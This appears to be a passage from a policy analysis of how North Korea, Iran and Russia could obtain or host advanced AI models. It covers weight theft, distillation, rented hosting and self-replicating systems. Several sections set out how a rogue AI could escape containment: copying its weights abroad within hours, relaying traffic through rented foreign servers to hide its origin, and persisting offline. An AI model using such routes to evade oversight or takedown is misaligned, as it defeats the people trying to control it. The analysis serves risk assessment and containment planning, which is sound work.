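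Stealing a leading closed model's weights could close that gap. A thief would have to get a very large file out of a well-guarded company, which can make this harder by limiting how fast data leaves its servers. At 1 megabit a second, a terabyte takes three months to transfer. North Korea has stolen billions of dollars in cryptocurrency and placed workers inside hundreds of American companies, so it has the skills and some of the access. There is no public evidence that North Korea, Iran or Russia has stolen such weights.

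A thief can also imitate a model without stealing its weights, by training another model on its answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. All three publish model weights, so if the accusation is correct, some of what they learned from Claude has reached anyone who downloads their models, including users in North Korea, Iran and Russia.

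Someone outside the government could also bring in a model and find a host willing to run it. This is most likely in Russia, which has commercial clouds with suitable accelerators and where some hosting companies have long ignored foreign complaints. A customer there would not have to explain much. Selectel, a Russian cloud provider, lets companies start large language models from a catalogue without complex setup and offers a gateway to more than 300 models. In Iran, Amirkabir University rents out GPUs on a smaller scale. North Korea has no known commercial market for AI computing, so a host there would almost certainly be the state.

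The remaining route is a system that copies itself. It would have to get its weights out, obtain and pay for a machine, and avoid removal. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on 86 tasks of this kind in *RepliBench* (2025). The models could rent cloud servers and copy weights out of systems with simple protections, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. Those results are old, and a stronger model would probably do better. A human accomplice could also supply an identity, as American helpers have done for North Korean job applicants.

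An AI system looking for computing power would have little reason to choose any of these countries. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world had 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025, more than 1,600 times the largest Russian total above. Nearly all of them are in places where networks are faster and payment is simpler. The sanctioned states' main appeal would be as a place to keep a backup, because a court order from Amsterdam or Virginia has no force there.

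### Do these states have too few chips to matter?

The argument for dismissing these states is that they have too little computing power. Kiselev's judgement that Russia is not a contender in the AI race fits the hardware figures. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or at most about 400 times Russia's largest total. Even the European Union, which is not a leader in AI hardware, had 50,000 H100-equivalents in Pilz and colleagues' dataset in March 2025, and the dataset covers only a fraction of what exists.

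On this view, a few hundred copies of last year's model would face defenders with far more copies of better models. The defenders would already have used those models to find and fix the weaknesses that an older one could exploit.

Running a model takes little computing power, and one copy can do serious harm. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state. They used Claude against roughly 30 organisations and got into a few. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, often sending several requests a second. Two H100 servers could sustain about that pace with a trillion-weight model. Anthropic closed the hackers' accounts, but it could not have cut off access to a model running on servers in Pyongyang.

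Kaplan's disclosure has extended the argument from running models to training them. backslashN called it "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. One such proposal, Plan A, would make advances in training methods public on the assumption that every cluster big enough to use them is monitored. If 10²⁶ operations are enough, smaller unmonitored clusters could use those methods too. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that covert projects are easier than Plan A assumes and that a pause in AI development could not last as long. Nesov was less alarmed, because the answer depends on how much computing the most dangerous abilities require, which nobody in the discussion knew.

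Much of the disagreement comes from people having different harms in mind. Automating AI research, or running fraud against millions of people, takes thousands of AI agents working for months. North Korea and Iran probably do not have enough hardware at home to do this, and Russia could do it only by diverting a large part of its computing hardware from other uses. Helping a team of 50 hackers, searching stolen files or advising on a weapon takes only one copy of a model, and sanctions do almost nothing to prevent that.

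The point about better-equipped defenders also applies more to some dangers than others. Software companies can repair flaws before an older model finds them, provided their customers install the repairs. No similar repair can protect the world from advice on making a pathogen. A 2026 model that can give dangerous help of that kind will still be able to in 2030, on whatever chips its owner has by then.

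The shortage of chips therefore protects other countries fairly well against these states building models that keep up with the leading ones. It will stop them from building a match for today's leading models for a few years at most, and it offers little protection if one of them obtains a single copy of such a model from abroad.

### How far outsiders could reach in each country

| | North Korea | Iran | Russia |
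|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting links | China and Russia together could remove all official addresses | The government can close the gateway in about two hours; outsiders would need nearly all its foreign carriers | Many routes; the departure of two large carriers in 2022 did little |
| Withholding parts | Could prevent a large cluster, but a few crates can cross the Chinese border | Harder supply since the war with the UAE route under strain; Turkey and China remain | Recorded server imports have fallen steeply; Chinese chips could replace some |
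| Intruding | Floods have cut internet access for hours; isolated machines are much harder | Attackers destroyed data at a bank and watched Tehran through its cameras | Attackers have wiped servers at an internet provider and disrupted an airline |
| Attacking physically | No known AI site to aim at; nuclear weapons | An airstrike destroyed the Sharif data center | Drones shut down three Yandex sites; nuclear weapons |

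Each country is vulnerable in a different way. North Korea is the easiest to disconnect from the internet because its neighbours control its cables, but it is also the hardest to search, since outsiders cannot name one building there that holds AI accelerators. Iran has the least protection from a physical attack, because it has no nuclear deterrent and two powerful enemies have already bombed it. Russia has the most computing power, commercial hosting and foreign links, so it is the most likely of the three to host a large system and the hardest to isolate. Its big sites are also the easiest to find, which helped Ukraine, but that would not help anyone find a system running on two rented servers.

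If a host government loses control of a system, it can enter the building and switch off the power, which outsiders cannot do. The Russian and Iranian governments could probably do this within hours of learning the address. If the host is protecting the system, foreign governments have only the options in the table.

### Does a connection give the system away?

One optimistic argument is that outsiders could contain a dangerous AI system without finding the building that houses it. The system would have to send data abroad to harm anyone there, so investigators could trace the data and whoever controls the link could cut the connection. If the system stayed offline to avoid this, it couldn't do any damage outside the country.

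The argument is strongest for a system that has no help from its host and must act in real time. Breaking into hundreds of foreign networks means exchanging data with all of them, and their owners keep logs. A system in North Korea would have to send all its traffic through two carriers whose governments can monitor it. A live connection also gives intruders a possible way in.

The amount of data is a poor clue, however. At about four bytes per token, 100 agents together produce roughly 0.1 megabits a second, less than one video call. The agents could send short written commands to rented computers in other countries, which would exchange the bulky data with the victims. Victims would then see an address in Amsterdam, for example, rather than one in Moscow or Pyongyang. Investigators could still trace the connection back through the rented computers, but they might need a court order for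 each one. Meanwhile, a satellite terminal or a single approved line through Iran's gateway would be enough to keep the system running.

Tracing an internet address also doesn't identify a particular machine, because many computers can share an address. An outsider could learn that an attack came from North Korea without knowing which city the machine was in.

The system may need only a brief connection, because it could send a complete copy of itself to a server abroad in a little over two hours on a gigabit line. Cutting the original link afterwards would leave that copy running. To prevent this, outsiders would have to notice and respond within those two hours, which is faster than any past takedown of a Russian host by police or carriers.

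People can also carry data in place of an internet connection. Hackers could have an isolated model search a program for flaws, carry the results out on a drive and use them from an apartment in China. North Korea already has more than a thousand IT workers abroad who could do this. This is slow and would not suit a system acting on its own, but a foreign network operator would have nothing to trace back to the machine.

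The argument fails altogether when the host state is the user. A security service could use a model to track dissidents through its own cameras, sort through files its hackers have already stolen, or help engineers design missiles. Iran's domestic network and North Korea's intranet could carry all of that traffic within the country. Other governments might want to stop such a system as much as one that was attacking their power grids, but cutting the country's external internet links would not stop it.
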